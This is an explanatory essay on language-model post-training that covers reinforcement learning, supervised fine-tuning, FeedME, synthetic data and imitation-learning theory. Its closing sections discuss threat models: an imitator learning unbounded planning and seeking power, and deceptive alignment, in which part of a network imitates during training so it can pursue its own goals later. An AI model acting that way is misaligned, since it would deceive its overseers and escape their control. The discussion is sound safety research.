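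How rare a behavior can be before reinforcement learning fails to strengthen it depends on the amount of training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to copy a scripted player in 9 million text puzzles. In these puzzles a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After the key has failed twice, switching tools is often better. The researchers varied how often the scripted player switched at that point, then trained the models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that group.

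When the scripted player had switched in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When it had switched in at most 1 in 232, none of 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning reduced the probability of these rare switches by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. The chance of success was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that the models had copied only 1 time in 232, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle world and changes with the training settings, but the finding suggests that a few demonstrations of a rare behavior could replace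 a great deal of reinforcement learning. These runs had no KL penalty, so the starting model influenced them only through what it made likely at the outset.

Partial credit can get around the problem. Clay and colleagues trained a Qwen model on one competition mathematics problem, which it initially solved in 3.92% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to just 10.2%. Also rewarding each of five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%, and the model combined partial steps into solutions that differed from the reference one. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. Improving substantially on the starting model can require exponentially many rewards in the worst case if only final answers are rewarded, while rewarding steps can raise the probability of answers that the model almost never gave.

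The partial credit in this experiment came from people who already knew the solution to a single problem, an advantage that training usually lacks. The reward model in ordinary RLHF falls between this kind of partial credit and right-or-wrong scoring. It scores only whole responses, but it can give a slightly better response a slightly higher score, so RLHF probably depends less on lucky discoveries than training on right-or-wrong answers does.

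### A better fine-tuned model can be a worse start

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether developers should start reinforcement learning from the SFT model with the best test scores. They used hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and more than a million GPU-hours. They fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on math solutions written by other models, varying the number of solutions, their length and the number of epochs. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without a KL penalty, and measured their average accuracy on seven math benchmarks.

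For Llama3-8B, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning. One reason was repetition, since eight epochs on the same data gave better SFT scores than two but visibly worse models after reinforcement learning. Another was short solutions, which models learned quickly but which left them gaining little from reinforcement learning. In one comparison on Llama3-8B, accuracy with varied data was about 5% lower than with repeated data after SFT, but about 6% higher after reinforcement learning. Some Qwen models even finished worse than if they had skipped SFT. A little repetition did help, though. In most experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

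Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One was pass@64, which gives a model 64 attempts at each problem. When they varied the amount of data and the number of epochs, pass@64 had a rank correlation of 0.95 with Llama3-8B's final accuracy, compared with 0.75 for ordinary accuracy. This makes sense if reinforcement learning mainly turns occasional successes into reliable ones. *TailSFT* (2026) similarly uses pass@K to measure how much there is for reinforcement learning to reward at the start.

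The other predictor was validation loss, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Validation loss predicted human ratings of InstructGPT's supervised models poorly, but a rising loss seems to be a good sign that a model has less to gain from reinforcement learning. This fits OpenAI's decision to start InstructGPT's reinforcement learning from separate models with low validation loss.

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the loss function instead of the data. It compared 19 fine-tuned models on logic puzzles before and after identical reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B, the loss function that gave the best score before reinforcement learning gave the worst score after it. Ranking models by pass@K before reinforcement learning did not always predict their ranking afterward either, so pass@K may be less reliable for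 comparing models trained with different losses.

Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the demonstrator and the learner. Suppose a demonstration opens with a clever step that helps only if the next ten steps are right. Copying that step is harmful if the learner can't complete the rest, because during reinforcement learning it will keep starting solutions that it fails to finish. Their method, PEAR, reduces the loss on a token when the learner is much less likely than the demonstrator to continue as the demonstration does. On the logic puzzles, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy after reinforcement learning from 13.1% to 38.3%. PEAR needs the demonstrator's probabilities, which human writers can't supply, so human-written data would require another model as a stand-in.

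Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) found an even weaker link between the two stages in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They made 361 versions of a set of worked solutions to school math problems, 360 of which had errors in 10% to 100% of the solutions, and fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B on each. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct. After SFT, accuracy was 43.61% with clean data and averaged 13.80% when every solution contained an error. After reinforcement learning, it was about 60% in both cases, and the correlation between scores before and after reinforcement learning was close to zero.

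The model still needed some demonstrations, since reinforcement learning without SFT reached only 35.00% accuracy. SFT on eight three-line examples with the right layout but wrong arithmetic raised the final accuracy to 69.30%, compared with 60.71% after SFT on thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of a solution from SFT and finds the reasoning through reinforcement learning.

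The worst of the 361 models solved only about 0.04% of problems after SFT and still ended within two percentage points of the clean baseline. This is compatible with the idea that reinforcement learning depends on early successes, because training involved 320,000 attempts, and even that success rate would produce about 60 correct answers to reward. The model had also learned some arithmetic in pretraining, which bad examples could suppress without erasing. A program checked every final answer against the correct one, whereas in RLHF the reward comes from people's comparisons. A false statement that labelers fail to notice doesn't lower the policy's reward, so errors copied from demonstrations could survive RLHF.

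## Who writes the demonstrations, and models trained without reinforcement learning

Contractors wrote every response in the demonstration data for the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models it sold to customers on a different mixture, which included model-written responses. Many researchers missed the difference and credited RLHF with the behavior of models that OpenAI had trained without it.

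### The models that OpenAI sold

OpenAI offered models such as text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 and called them InstructGPT models. Because the InstructGPT paper was about RLHF, people assumed that RLHF had produced them. OpenAI mentioned a "similar but slightly different training method" in a side note to its announcement but gave no details.

OpenAI later published an index of its models for researchers, in which it called the method FeedME and described it as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The next model, text-davinci-003, however, was trained with reinforcement learning. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* cites the index and describes training with PPO against a reward model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at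 OpenAI, called text-davinci-003 largely equivalent but not identical to the InstructGPT models.

| Model | Pretrained model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | None |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 (GPT-3.5) | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002 (GPT-3.5) | Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO |

### The mode-collapse correction

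In 2022 a widely read essay on the forum LessWrong described how little text-davinci-002's answers varied. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied in nearly the same words every time that there was no one answer. Making the sampling more random didn't help much, because the output became nonsense before it became a different sensible answer.

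The author called this mode collapse and attributed it to RLHF in the essay's title. The explanation was plausible in theory, because supervised training rewards a model for matching the variety in its data, whereas reinforcement learning with a weak penalty favors whichever answer scores best. The author discussed the findings with dozens of people over several months, and none objected that OpenAI might not have used RLHF on this model. After several sources said so, the author retitled the essay and added a correction.

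After the correction, the behavior of text-davinci-002 no longer counted as direct evidence against RLHF. It showed that a model can collapse when its final training uses only the cloning loss. This is compatible with the loss being mass-covering. If the responses that labelers rate 7 out of 7 resemble one another, a model that copies them faithfully will also produce a narrow range of responses.

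Even after the correction, the author thought RLHF seemed to cause mode collapse too, and the essay included other people's examples from RLHF models, such as one whose stories always ended in a wedding party. RLHF may also have contributed indirectly to the collapse of text-davinci-002. Leike said that the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few if any from models that had only been through pretraining. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have copied a narrowness that reinforcement learning had produced. The comparison with davinci had another flaw, because the two models don't share a pretrained model and so differ in more than fine-tuning.

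A follow-up by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, repeated the random-number test on text-davinci-003 and found no collapse to 97. Over four prompts, two of them from the original essay, the pretrained model's answers weren't consistently more varied than the fine-tuned models'. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty preserves variety during RLHF, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such safeguard. This explanation is doubtful if OpenAI used settings like those in the InstructGPT paper, under which the penalty for dropping a common style is tiny. The researchers also acknowledge that the mathematical bound behind their argument may be too loose to matter.

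Random numbers are also a narrow test. One commenter on the follow-up, who had written a lot of poetry with both models, found text-davinci-003 much less varied than text-davinci-002. In a classical Japanese form, text-davinci-003 produced only greeting-card sentiment, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics. Measuring the spread of probability over the next token can miss this kind of sameness. The model with the wedding parties, for example, may have had many possible wordings at every step.

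Meta's Llama 2 chat models allow a cleaner comparison, because the developers could sample the same model before and after RLHF. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, drew 25 responses to each of 10 factual and 10 creative prompts at a range of temperatures, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. RLHF removed most of the supervised model's variety on factual prompts, but the two versions were similarly varied on creative ones. Reinforcement learning therefore narrowed the answers mostly where users want a single answer. The Gwern.net overview *mode collapse* attributes the loss of variety to post-training methods like RLHF or instruction tuning, and the evidence supports this broader explanation better than one that blames either method alone.

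### Choosing a response instead of writing one

FeedME falls between demonstrations and reinforcement learning. It uses the cloning loss and does not estimate a reward. But for many of the responses, people rated the response instead of writing it, and RLHF also relies on this kind of judgment.

The connection can be made exact. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward on a prompt x,

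J = Σ π(y|x) R(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y, and R is the reward. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights. Because ∇π equals π ∇ log π, the gradient of the average reward is

∇J = average of R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x),

where the average is over responses that the model itself writes. This is the policy gradient. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes it out next to the gradient for supervised fine-tuning, which moves the weights along the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over a fixed set of demonstrations.

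Suppose the model writes ten responses and a labeler keeps two, and the reward is 1 for each kept response and 0 for the rest. The log-probabilities of the kept responses have gradients g₁ and g₂. The policy gradient estimated from all ten responses is (g₁ + g₂)/10, since the other eight contribute nothing. Fine-tuning on the two kept responses moves the weights along (g₁ + g₂)/2. This is the same direction with a step five times as long, a difference that a smaller learning rate would cancel.

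*STaR* (2022) makes this argument for a method in which a model writes out its reasoning and then trains only on reasoning that led to a correct answer. The equivalence is approximate in practice. STaR takes several gradient steps on the same batch, and after the first step the samples no longer come from the current model. It also takes the most likely token at each step instead of sampling, which may bias the reasoning that the model explores. FeedME was further from a true policy gradient, because its samples came from other models and it mixed in human-written demonstrations. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is the furthest, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats it as the special case where every reward is 1 and the dataset is independent of the model.

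The eight rejected responses have no direct effect on the update, whereas in PPO a response that scores worse than expected becomes less likely. Leaving out the failures wastes information but makes training stable. The logarithm of a probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, so a method that keeps lowering the probability of failures can wreck the model, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* warns.

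Selection can also narrow a model quickly. Suppose a model gives a cautious template answer half the time and a more direct answer the other half. If labelers give top marks to 60% of the template answers and 20% of the direct ones, the selected data will contain three template answers for every direct one. A model that copies these data perfectly will use the template 75% of the time. If the developers sample from the new model and select again, the figure rises to 90%, then to 96% after a third round. The model narrows even though labelers give some direct answers top marks in every round and the loss never penalizes variety. This is one way FeedME could have produced mode collapse, but OpenAI hasn't published the data that would settle it.

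### What Llama 2's developers concluded about writing

Meta started Llama 2's supervised stage with public instruction data, but Touvron and colleagues found that many third-party datasets lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. Results improved notably when they replaced millions of those examples with several thousand from paid annotators, who wrote both the prompt and the response. The team stopped after 27,540 annotations and noted that their findings were similar to those of *LIMA*, which had used far fewer examples.

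To check quality, the team compared 180 of the human-written responses with responses from the fine-tuned model. The team was surprised to find that the model's responses were often competitive with the annotators', and decided to devote more of its annotation effort to preference comparisons. Meta eventually collected about 1.4 million of them.

Touvron and colleagues prefer having annotators compare responses to having them write demonstrations. One reason is that a model trained to imitate demonstrations copies the poor ones along with the good ones and can't exceed the skill of the best annotators. Another is that annotators differ a great deal in how they write but are arguably more consistent when they compare two responses. The team suggests that RLHF is the main reason language models write better than human annotators on some tasks, and that supervised data "may no longer be the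 gold standard".

The check of 180 examples is weak evidence for such a general view. It shows that the model had learned to write roughly as well as the people it copied, which is what cloning should achieve. The check didn't test what better writers would have added, and the team had seen that switching annotation vendors could markedly change the resulting model. As with OpenAI's Reddit summaries, nobody tested spending the same money on excellent demonstrations. It is plausible that judging is easier than writing, but Llama 2 doesn't measure how much this matters.

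After this decision, the team continued to fine-tune, but on responses written by the model. The latest model wrote several responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the team fine-tuned on those. Touvron and colleagues call this rejection sampling and count it as one of their two RLHF algorithms, alongside PPO. They used only rejection sampling up to the fourth of five RLHF versions, then added PPO on top. A model labeled "RLHF" therefore may or may not have been trained with PPO. These early versions differ from text-davinci-002 in that a reward model chose their samples, whereas OpenAI's labelers rated the samples for text-davinci-002 directly.

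Training a model on its own best outputs can make it lose abilities. Llama 2's third RLHF version learned only from the second version's samples, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Bringing back the best samples from all earlier versions largely fixed this. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, takes a similar precaution by restarting each round of fine-tuning from the same base model and using the verified recordings from every round so far. Reinforcement learning follows once the gains from these rounds level off.

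### Responses that models write

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, has a supervised stage in which a model writes and revises the responses. The developers give requests for harmful content to a model that RLHF has already made helpful. The model answers, criticizes its answer in light of a written principle, and rewrites the answer to address the criticism. It can repeat the critique and revision with other principles. The developers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers with the usual cloning loss. Touvron and colleagues summarize the method as replacing human-labeled fine-tuning data with self-critiques and revisions, and replacing the people who rank outputs with a model in the later reinforcement learning stage.

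People still write the principles, and human comparisons shaped the model that does the revising. The human contribution is more general than before, since one sentence about what to avoid can affect thousands of responses. It also depends on the model applying that sentence correctly, whereas a contractor who writes a response applies the principle directly.

Distillation is a simpler method, in which a weaker model learns to copy responses written by a stronger one. For Llama 2, Meta generated samples for rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter model, then trained the smaller chat models on the selected responses. Distillation is especially attractive for long tasks such as online research, where an expert demonstration would have to record every search, every page and every decision about what to read next. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, describes collecting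 such recordings by hand as labor-intensive, costly and hard to scale. It presents two alternatives, which are training a model on a stronger model's successful attempts and repeatedly fine-tuning a model on data it has produced itself.

### How much people still write

The most detailed public count is in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, was fine-tuned on about 2.25 million examples. Two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the responses. For one set of programming problems, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions per problem, and the developers kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. They thus combined distillation with selection, using a program to select responses where FeedME used labelers.

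People contributed more to the prompts. Some came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, and others from OpenAssistant and Aya, which volunteers wrote. But for Olmo 3 Think, DeepSeek R1 wrote new responses even to these prompts.

Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, was trained on about 2.15 million supervised examples. Here too, models wrote most of the responses. The developers replaced old answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, and GPT models generated the 228,000 or so examples of tool use. Human-written answers are most likely to come from Aya, OpenAssistant and FLAN, which recasts older academic datasets as instructions. Together these sources supply 197,100 examples, or 9% of the total. If all of those responses are human-written and few others are, people wrote less than a tenth of the data, and they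 wrote it for earlier projects. Another 69 examples are labeled "hardcoded". The developers probably wrote these themselves, because facts such as a model's own name are hard to get from another company's model, and the Olmo team had to filter out responses that mentioned other developers.

The published recipes of the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek also rely heavily on models, although the extent is harder to express as a percentage. *Olmo 3* attributes the strong factual knowledge of the smaller Qwen 3 models to distillation from Qwen's largest model. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics and programming, first with supervised fine-tuning on data from each expert's area and then with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek combined the experts through on-policy distillation, which doesn't require finished responses from a person or a model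 to copy. Instead, the student writes its own responses and learns to bring its token probabilities closer to a teacher's.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps the same order of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, and makes no changes to the algorithms. The developers put nearly all their effort into automated pipelines that generate tasks, reference solutions and reward signals, and they credit these pipelines with essentially all of the improvement. DeepSeek's supervised data may still include human-written examples, but the published recipes suggest that people supply questions, standards and checks while models write most of the answers. The companies with the strongest models disclose less about their data, so their human-written share could be larger.

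Cost explains much of the change. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human preference comparison costs about $1.30, while generating a pair of responses and having a model judge them costs one or two cents. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the preferred responses and then trained them on the comparisons. For $1,000, they could get 769 human-labeled examples or, for the helpfulness task, about 98,000 synthetic ones. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. When trained on $13,000 worth of human data, two of the three models beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summarization.

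This experiment mainly compares human and AI choices between responses, since models also wrote many of the responses in the human-labeled datasets. Writing a good answer usually takes a contractor longer than picking between two, so the price gap is probably even wider for demonstrations. However, the estimate of one or two cents covers only running the models. Other developers had already paid to train the generator and the judge, partly on human-produced data. An AI judge also decided which trained model was better, though it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

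Demonstrations generated by another model can also stop helping. When the Olmo 3 team fine-tuned its supervised reasoning model further on responses from Qwen3 32B, performance fell, and the team concluded that the model was "approaching saturation on learning from imitation". The team then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. It paired the same kind of response with a deliberately worse one and trained the model to prefer the better one, which improved performance.

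## The limits and the safety of copying a demonstrator

The saturation that the Olmo 3 team saw is a practical limit of imitation. Alignment researchers have been at least as interested in the possibility that imitation is safer. A system that only copies people should stay within the range of what people do, while a system that pursues a goal may reach it by means that no demonstrator used or would approve of. Whether a model copies behavior or pursues an inferred goal could therefore affect how dangerous it becomes as it grows more capable.

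### The appeal of a copycat

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, considers a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. A copycat seems never to do anything its user wouldn't do, so if the user would not scheme to take over the world, neither would the copycat. Christiano values this protection because it is simple and easy to understand.

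Some objections to copying a demonstrator are not serious. Although no person is in an AI's situation, a person can operate the AI by remote control, so that their choices have the same format as the AI's. If the person notices things that the AI's sensors miss, the AI predicts the person's choices as well as it can from its own sensor readings. An AI that copies a person can still use planning algorithms, since running one may be the best way to predict which plan the person will follow.

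Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't guarantee that a model will do only what its demonstrators would do, because it minimizes the divergence from the demonstrators to the model, which hardly penalizes behavior that the demonstrators never show. Suppose a model behaves exactly like its demonstrators 99% of the time and does something they would never do in the other 1%. Its average loss is only 0.01 nats higher than a perfect copy's, because the bad behavior never appears in the demonstrations and affects the loss only by taking probability away from the good behavior. The reverse divergence, from the model to the demonstrators, would be infinite. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes a similar point about pretrained models, which produce a wide variety of text, including text that no person would write.

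The rule "never do anything I wouldn't do" requires a small reverse divergence. To measure that divergence, developers would need to know how likely a person was to write each of the model's outputs, which a set of demonstrations doesn't tell them.

### The robot that learns to fail

Christiano's main objection is that a machine often can't do exactly what a person does, and the closest it can get may be useless. Suppose a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

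By several natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. If it does, the divergence from the robot to the person is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. If the robot ever succeeds slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. A judge shown a single attempt can tell whether the robot or the person made it in 97.5% of cases if the robot always fails, and in every case if the robot always succeeds slowly.

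The SFT loss uses the divergence in the other direction, which is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person usually succeeds quickly, which the robot can never do. To compare policies anyway, we can suppose that the robot's policy assigns a probability of one in a million to a fast success.

| Robot's behavior | Divergence from robot to person (nats) | SFT loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 | 13.12 |
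| Fails half the time, otherwise succeeds slowly | Infinite | 13.16 |
| Fails 1% of the time, otherwise succeeds slowly | Infinite | 13.35 |

So the SFT loss is also slightly lower when the robot fails. Almost all of the loss comes from the fast successes that the robot can't reproduce, and succeeding slowly doesn't reduce the loss because no demonstration contains a slow success.

A language model can write any token, so it isn't blocked in the way the robot is, but it may lack the ability the demonstrator used to produce the tokens. Suppose an expert with a calculator answers multiplication problems by writing down only the product. A model might be able to find the product by writing out the working, just as the robot could succeed slowly, but these demonstrations would train it to state a product immediately, often a wrong one. Similarly, the model may learn to make up facts if the demonstrator's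 answers rely on knowledge the model lacks.

### Better demonstrators, or maximization

Christiano's objection concerns demonstrators who are more capable than the learner. It seems easier to handle people who are bad at the task, because the AI can imitate a person working with the help of another AI. For example, one AI might handle a robot's basic movements while a person decides how to combine them, and a second AI could be trained on the results to make those decisions itself. Performance could then go well beyond what people can do alone. But this help makes the block-stacking problem worse, because a better demonstrator is harder for the learner to match.

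For learners that can't match the demonstrator, Christiano suggested maximization as a fallback. The system could maximize a reward inferred from the demonstrator's results, as in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behavior. The second option is close to RLHF. A rater could give the slow robot a good score even though no one had demonstrated slow stacking. Christiano thought this fallback was sensible and the only response researchers really understood at the time, but he still wanted to repair direct imitation because maximization has its own problems.

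Inferring a reward doesn't always leave imitation behind, either. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm from 2004 describes behavior by a list of features, which for driving might include collisions and the time spent in each lane, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Each round has two steps:

1. The algorithm finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
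2. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy to maximize the reward with those weights.

The rounds end when no choice of weights gives the expert more than a tiny lead over the learner's policies. Some mixture of those policies then has almost the same average features as the expert, so it scores about the same as the expert under any weights. Christiano has pointed out that the "reward" works as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner, and that the finished system reproduces every quirk of the expert that the features can measure.

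The method can therefore fail in the same way as the copycat. In another of Christiano's examples, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star that the learner can't reach. Collecting stars is then the surest sign of a human player, so the inferred reward may depend mostly on stars. The learner spends its time chasing them and gets a low score, although it could have scored as well as the person. Christiano's solution is for the person to stop collecting stars. Likewise, the person could stack the blocks slowly, and the expert with the calculator could write out the working. Demonstrations that include a long chain of reasoning, like those used for Olmo 3 Think, are easier for the learner to copy than bare answers for the same reason.

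### Small errors over many steps

Even when a learner could match its demonstrator, it will make some mistakes, and how much they matter depends on whether it can recover. A policy with a 1% chance of an error at each step completes 100 steps without one about 37% of the time. If it recovers immediately from each error, it wastes an average of one step in 100. If its first error leads to situations that the demonstrations never covered and it never recovers, it wastes an average of about 37 steps in 100.

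The penalty for long tasks is clearest when errors are rare. The table assumes an error rate of 0.1% per step.

| Steps | Chance of no errors | Average steps wasted with immediate recovery | Average steps wasted with no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 82% | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 67% | 0.4 | 70.5 |

If a cloned policy can't recover from its errors, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of wasted steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that this is close to the worst case. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the policy errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. The policy's total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Roughly, there are T chances to make the first error, and that error can spoil up to T steps. Some tasks come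 close to this limit, so no better bound holds in general.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) address this problem by collecting demonstrations in the situations the learner gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger, starts by cloning the expert. The cloned policy then performs the task while the expert records what they would have done at each step. The algorithm adds these corrections to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. If the final policy errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, its total loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where T is the length of the task and u is the most loss a single error can add if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the penalty grows only in proportion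 to T.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off the track, with a human expert demonstrating the steering. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were all alike and never showed how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training, and never after 15. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the program always jumped well before reaching them and never demonstrated what to do right next to one. In a handwriting task, where the learner read a word letter by letter and used each guess to help make the next, DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. Only a small part of the learner's input depended on its earlier guesses, whereas a language model reads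 everything it has written so far.

Applying DAgger to a language model with human experts would require asking people, at every token, how to continue the model's flawed drafts. On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4, does much the same with a teacher model in place of the human experts. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own text, including its mistakes. It needs no expert, but the reward indicates only how well a response turned out, not how to correct it.

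### When length stops mattering

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how much a learner can achieve with a given number of demonstrations, and found that cloning with the SFT loss may suffer no penalty for length at all. Let n be the number of complete demonstrations, R the largest possible total reward, and N the number of policies the learner could end up with. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

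8R ln(2N/δ) / n.

The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of steps. With a million possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and a δ of 5%, the shortfall is at most 14% of R, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. If the only reward is one point for a correct final answer, longer tasks are no harder to clone. If every step can earn a point, R and the bound grow in proportion to the length, not to its square.

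The proof counts whole runs instead of steps. The learner and the expert face the same situations until the learner first does something the expert would not. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and a single disagreement can reduce the reward by at most R. The older analysis picked up an extra factor of T when it moved from the expert's situations to the learner's, and counting whole runs avoids that factor.

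The result holds only if the set of possible policies includes the expert's own, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner reuses what it learns across steps, as a transformer does by using the same weights for every token. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using the same network design for expert and learner, and found that runs of 500 steps were no harder to clone than runs of 50. On a task closer to language, in which a small transformer had to close nested brackets, the learner fell further short of the expert as sequences got longer, apparently because longer sequences also require a more complicated policy.

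Demonstrations written by people fit the first two conditions poorly, because different contractors answer the same prompt differently. With varied experts and a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, and in the worst case even an interactive expert doesn't help. This matters less if each response gets a single score, because the bound then still doesn't depend on length. The requirement that the learner be able to represent the expert is a more serious problem. It excludes cases like the robot that can't stack blocks quickly, and a language model may be in the same position whenever a contractor knows something it doesn't or can do something it can't.

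The same requirement helps to reconcile the theory with the kart experiment. DAgger's large advantage came with a learner that steered by a weighted sum of pixel values, which could hardly have represented how a human drives. Foster and colleagues also constructed cases in which an interactive expert helps a great deal. In one, the expert's opening move is hard to copy, but correcting a bad opening is easy. An interactive learner can learn the correction instead of the opening, while a learner with only demonstrations must learn to imitate the opening.

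### Whether copying a planner produces a planner

In 2019 the AI researcher David Krueger argued that imitation could fail more dangerously than by producing a learner that does its task badly. Human decisions come from planning, so a flexible model trained to reproduce them should learn to approximate that planning. The approximation won't be exact, and some inexact planners are dangerous. People plan a limited distance ahead and want a limited amount of anything, but a model might learn to plan without these limits because a planner without them is simpler to describe. Acquiring power and resources would help such a planner achieve almost any goal.

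Cohen and Hutter answer this argument and five others in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025). They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took over and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to tell from one, whereas an advanced imitation learner should imitate people well.

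Cohen and Hutter summarize Krueger's premise as the claim that doing something optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would. They accept that a learner prefers simple explanations but argue that optimal planning doesn't fit the data. If planning optimally means seizing control of the world to ensure success, no human has ever done it, even when spending hours on the wording of a paper. A model could plan optimally in a few special contexts and imitate human planning everywhere else, but it would be more complicated than one that always imitates humans. And if a small change would make a slightly wrong planner imitate humans more accurately, training will tend to make that change.

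Krueger has replied that this describes an ideal statistical learner better than a neural network. A network might suddenly learn to plan and only later learn the human limits on planning, and it would be dangerous in between. This worry seems limited for SFT, because a model training on fixed demonstrations predicts tokens in existing text and takes no actions. Its ability to plan without those limits would matter only if developers stopped training too early or if the model never fully learned the limits.

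Cohen and Hutter's case is weakest where it draws on history. The people in the training data have not taken over the world, but almost none of them could have, so their behavior is weak evidence of what they would do with that ability. A highly capable imitator might be in that unfamiliar position. Even so, the argument shifts the burden of proof, because it describes a training target that is safe if the model reaches it.

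They also consider a version of deceptive alignment in which part of the network has its own goals and imitates people during training so that it can act on those goals later. They reply that during training this part would do nothing useful except approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually replace the scheming part with something simpler or more useful. They are less confident in this argument because it depends on how the network is built.

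### Adding reinforcement learning to a cloned model

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitation learners, which are trained to be as human-like as possible, with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent as possible. They consider these reinforcement learners dangerous. A model trained with SFT and then RLHF goes through both kinds of training, and their defense of imitation mostly stops applying once reinforcement learning begins. Cloning tends to make any small change that brings the model closer to human behavior, whereas reinforcement learning tends to make any small change that earns more reward. If a cloned planner gives up early because people do, and persisting would earn more reward, reinforcement learning will tend to remove that limit. Krueger's conclusion is thus easier to defend for a model trained with reinforcement learning than for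 the pure imitators he wrote about.

How much this matters depends on what the reward covers. InstructGPT's reward model scored one response at a time, which does little to encourage planning beyond the end of that response. Training an agent on tasks with hundreds of steps is closer to what Cohen and Hutter warn about.

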